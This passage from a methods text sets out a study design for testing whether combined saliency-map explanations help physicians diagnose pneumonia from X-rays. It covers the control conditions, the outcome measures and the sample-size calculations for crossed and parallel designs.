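### A design for testing combined explanations

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a combined explanation would help its physicians detect pneumonia on X-rays. It could compare five conditions, each showing the AI's suggestion and confidence.

| Condition | What the physician also sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | The starting point for the others |
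| Control map | A map made for another patient with the same suggested finding | Against no explanation: whether any plausible map changes decisions |
| Best single method | The map that did best on separate cases | Against the control: whether information about this prediction helps |
| Plain average | The average of several methods' maps | Against the best single method: whether merging helps |
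| Adjusted combination | The same average, with regions, baseline and display suited to the task | Against the plain average: whether adjustment helps |

The control map matters because people sometimes improve with maps that carry no useful information. Müller cites a study of age estimation in which participants were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. A map from another patient looks like a real explanation and will usually highlight the lungs, but it contains no information about the current X-ray. The study should use archived cases so that it doesn't affect any patient's care, and researchers should tell the physicians about the control afterward.

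If the adjusted combination performs best, the hospital still won't know whether it needs to merge several methods. A sixth condition, the best single method with the same adjustments, would test this. If the hospital can run only five conditions, it could replace the plain average with this one.

The study should measure four outcomes:

- Decision accuracy is the share of correct diagnoses, reported separately for right and wrong advice.
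- Detection of model errors is the share of wrong suggestions that physicians reject. It needs to appear next to the share of right suggestions they reject, because someone who rejected everything would detect every error. Physicians could also examine a model with a planted fault, such as a reliance on hospital labels, and say what is wrong with it.
- Prediction of the model's output shows whether physicians have learned how the model behaves. They see a new case without the AI's suggestion and say what the model will predict.
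- Time per case shows what the explanation costs. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, it rose from 36.0 seconds with no explanation to 39.6 with maps and 43.1 with maps and text.

People can use an explanation to predict a model's output without knowing how the model uses the features. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 members of the public to predict the output of models with five features. When participants could see signed attribution scores, they mostly added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. This works well for SHAP, whose scores are meant to be added up. An ensemble of absolute values would do badly on such a test because its scores have no signs.

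After practising with explanations, the physicians should therefore also predict the model's outputs without them. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people who had practised with explanations still predicted better without them than people who had never had them, so they had learned something about the model. For images, the team could cover a region and ask the physicians whether the model's suggestion will change.

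### How many physicians the test needs

Suppose physicians are right in 70% of cases with the best single method, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with a combination. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with equal groups, the number of independent decisions per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25\big]}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

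The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

Decisions by the same physician are not independent, because some physicians are better than others. If each physician judges $m$ cases in a single condition, and the correlation between two decisions by the same physician is $\rho$, the number of decisions must be multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 40 cases and a correlation of 0.02, this factor is 1.78. The hospital then needs about 2,225 decisions, or 56 physicians, per condition. Five conditions would take 280 physicians, more than twice the number of participants in the largest study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

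Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that 0.02 is a reasonable assumption. Their simpler statistical model gives a variance of 0.056 between participants and 0.400 between images, on a log-odds scale where the remaining random variation is about 3.29. Participants account for about 1.5% of the total variance and images for about 11%. X-rays differ in difficulty much more than physicians differ in skill, so unless every condition uses the same X-rays, one explanation could appear better only because it came with easier cases.

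A crossed design needs fewer physicians. Each physician works under all five conditions, with different X-rays in each, and the team rotates the X-rays so that each appears equally often in every condition. Differences in skill then cancel out, and the requirement falls to $1{,}250 \times (1 - 0.02) = 1{,}225$ decisions per condition. If each physician judges 40 cases, eight per condition, the study needs about 153 physicians instead of 280. With 80 cases each, it needs 77.

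This calculation assumes that the explanations help all physicians about equally across all cases, and that experience with one explanation does not affect how physicians use the next. If the effect varies, the study needs more physicians or more cases. To limit carry-over between explanations, Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions, required breaks between them and told participants that each condition used a different AI model.

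The numbers also cover only one comparison and one outcome. Testing all four comparisons in the table, with a stricter significance threshold of 1.25% for each, would take about 42% more physicians, so the hospital should name its main comparison in advance. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, only about 370 decisions per condition will involve wrong advice. That is enough to detect a rise of about ten percentage points in the share of wrong suggestions that physicians reject, for example from 50% to 60%, but not a rise of five points.

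Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect. Confirming a rise from 87.7% to 88.5%, the maps' effect in the neurosurgeon trial, would take about 25,700 independent decisions per condition. A hospital that cannot recruit 77 physicians could compare only two conditions, such as the best single method and the adjusted combination. With 40 cases per condition, 31 physicians would be enough to detect the original five-point difference.
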